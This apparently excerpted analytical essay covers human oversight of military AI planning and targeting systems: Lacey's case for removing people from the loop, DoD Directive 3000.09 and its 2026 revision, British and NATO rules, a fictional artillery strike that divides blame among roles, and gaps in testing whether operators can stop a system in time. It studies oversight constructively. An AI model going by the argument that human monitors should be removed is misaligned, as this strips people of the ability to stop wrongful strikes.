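Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030. He argues that any force that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. His prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people, which he expects by 2035 at the latest. He points out that the Maven Smart System helped US forces plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, about one every four minutes. Lacey still sees a need for officers, and wants them to understand war as deeply as possible, because the machines would fight according to the intent people had given them.

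A related argument is that if a person has to approve every step, a headquarters needs enough staff for each step and has to work in an order people can follow. AI would then speed up the work at each desk but leave the old sequence in place. Without those approvals, an army could replan continuously with a much smaller staff, which would also be harder for an enemy to find and attack.

How much approval slows a force depends on the decision. If a force takes 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, a five-minute approval adds about 0.2%. If a missile will hit in three minutes, the same approval comes too late. Speed also helps only if the targets are right, and the campaign Lacey cites included the strike on the school in Minab.

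Small delays add up, however. If a system changes 200 tasks an hour and each approval takes five minutes, the approvals need about 17 officers working without a break. A force that insisted on this could well lose to one that didn't. This is a strong argument against approving every change, but a weaker one against keeping people on the loop, since a monitor delays the system only by intervening. To justify removing the monitor as well, Lacey would have to show that human interventions do more harm than the faults they stop.

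### What Directive 3000.09 covers

US rules don't require a human in the loop for every weapon. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets. Once activated, autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further human intervention, though some have a supervisor who can halt them. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected.

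The directive doesn't ban any of these. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 version by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. Annett and Giordano therefore overstate the directive's requirements when they write that it mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems.

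DoD Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Operators must have adequate training and an interface that is easy to understand. If a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. The entry *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, also lists a requirement that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

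Planning software mostly falls outside these rules because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. If software ranks 50 targets, an officer picks the first, and a missile flies to it, the missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The ranking software isn't a weapon system, so the directive doesn't require anyone to retest it when its memory changes. The law of war and other Pentagon policies still apply to the officer's decision.

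CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes to close part of this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That definition would cover a system that produces the target list, but probably not one that only moves fuel and engineers, even though such moves determined the direction of attack in the overnight example.

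### Was the directive changed in 2026?

The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had last updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, which meant by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days.

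A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Supporters of a revision also have a case, because the existing terms are unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says that people routinely confuse the categories of weapon, along with the newer term "agentic warfare", and describes the update as a chance to tighten the definitions.

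Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the House version of Congress's defence bill also required the Pentagon to update the directive. It covered many of the same issues as the Senate's but was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

### British and NATO rules

According to The Cove, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on AI call for "appropriate human oversight", while its wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles for AI in defence, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility.

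Both sets of rules concern AI in defence generally, so they can apply to planning software that the US directive leaves out, but they are vaguer about what a force must do. "Oversight" suggests somebody is watching the system, whereas a force could satisfy NATO's wording by judging carefully beforehand and naming a person who answers for the result. British and American officers in a NATO headquarters could follow all these rules and still disagree about whether a particular change needs approval.

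British policy treats involvement as a way to achieve control, but a person can be involved without having control. The commander in the overnight example was involved in the decision to attack, but she didn't control the choice of direction. None of the British or NATO phrases defines which of the five roles a person has to fill or how much time they must have.

### Who is responsible when the roles are divided

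In the following fictional case, an artillery brigade uses a system that proposes strikes and sends the approved ones to the guns.

- The commander asks for "recent" target information. The configurer turns this into a limit of 72 hours, and the commander accepts the setting without looking at it.
- At 09:00 the data supplier receives an unconfirmed report that villagers are fleeing by boat from a landing stage on the target list. He has no authority to suspend the record, so he attaches a note.
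- At 11:00 the reviewer has 20 minutes to check 40 strikes. Her screen shows that the landing stage's record is 60 hours old, which is within the limit, but it doesn't show notes. She approves the strike.
- At 13:50 the monitor sees crowded boats on a drone's video and calls the duty officer.
- At 13:56 the duty officer pauses the system, but it sent the order to the guns a minute earlier. The shells land at 14:00 and kill 11 people.

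Everybody did part of their job. The table separates what each person contributed from how far they were at fault.

| Person | What would probably have prevented the deaths | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Letting the data supplier suspend doubtful records | Serious, because he accepted an arrangement that separated knowledge from authority |
| Configurer | A shorter age limit | Moderate, because he didn't show the commander what 72 hours would allow |
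| Data supplier | A phone call to the reviewer | Slight if nobody had told him that she couldn't see notes |
| Reviewer | Refusing to approve strikes she had no time to check | Moderate, because her approval implied a check she hadn't made |
| Monitor | Nothing within her authority, if she called at once | None |
| Duty officer | Radioing the guns to cease fire | Depends on whether he knew that a pause doesn't recall orders |

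Until the monitor called, nobody who knew about the boats had the authority to stop the strike. The developer who left notes off the reviewer's screen shares responsibility for that.

Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea that autonomous systems create a gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads to their use. Annett and Giordano say that spreading authority among designers, commanders and operators makes it less clear who is responsible. The artillery case supports both claims, because people make every decision in the chain but the chain alone doesn't show how to divide the blame.

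Hepworth and colleagues would hold the whole unit accountable. When the arrangement itself fails, this is more fitting than blaming whoever touched the system last, but it may leave no individual with a reason to fix the problem. A commander can reduce this risk by naming one person to answer for each hand-over, such as when the data supplier passes notes to the reviewer.

According to Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 makes commanders at every level personally accountable for duties concerning censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance. These duties don't cover outdated targets, so a rule about those would have to come from elsewhere.

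### A gap in testing

Exercises could show whether people in these roles can stop a bad strike in time. Richard and colleagues identify eight assumptions behind established testing methods. One, which they call supervisability, is that people can supervise the system. They assess what current methods can prove about the other seven, but not about this one.

They give two reasons. First, supervisability is a property of the operator and the system together, so testing it requires experiments on people, which the testing practices they reviewed didn't include. Second, testing it requires knowing how the system currently behaves. Suppose an operator has learned that 3% of a system's plans are bad and checks them accordingly. If the system's memory changes over weeks of use and 12% of its plans are now bad, the operator trusts it too much, but a researcher without an up-to-date error rate couldn't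 tell.

These are fair reasons to limit a study, but Richard and colleagues conclude that until there are criteria for adequate situation awareness, intervention time and workload, the official promise of human oversight rests on an operator's presence rather than on evidence. They examined only public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, so classified work may already provide some of these criteria.

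One way to make the case for trusting a system is to present a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For supervision, the claim has to be specific, such as "With up to 40 strikes an hour, this staff stops at least 90% of wrongful strikes before the guns fire." The evidence would come from exercises with planted faults. If the staff stopped all of 29 independent faults, testers could have 95% confidence in the 90% figure. A 99% figure would require stopping 299 faults without a miss for the same confidence.

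The argument has to include reasons to think the exercise resembles the real operation. The workload and the faults would have to be realistic, as with seeded errors in plan review. Testers should also include people in all five roles at once. In the artillery case, the data supplier, the reviewer and the monitor might each have passed a separate test, and the note would still not have reached the reviewer.

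Such results would go out of date when the system's behaviour changed. Richard and colleagues recommend that where evidence is missing, somebody should take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty, and permission to use the system should expire on a set date. For supervision, the official who approves a system could state in writing that nobody has tested whether its operators can stop it in time, and set a deadline for testing it.
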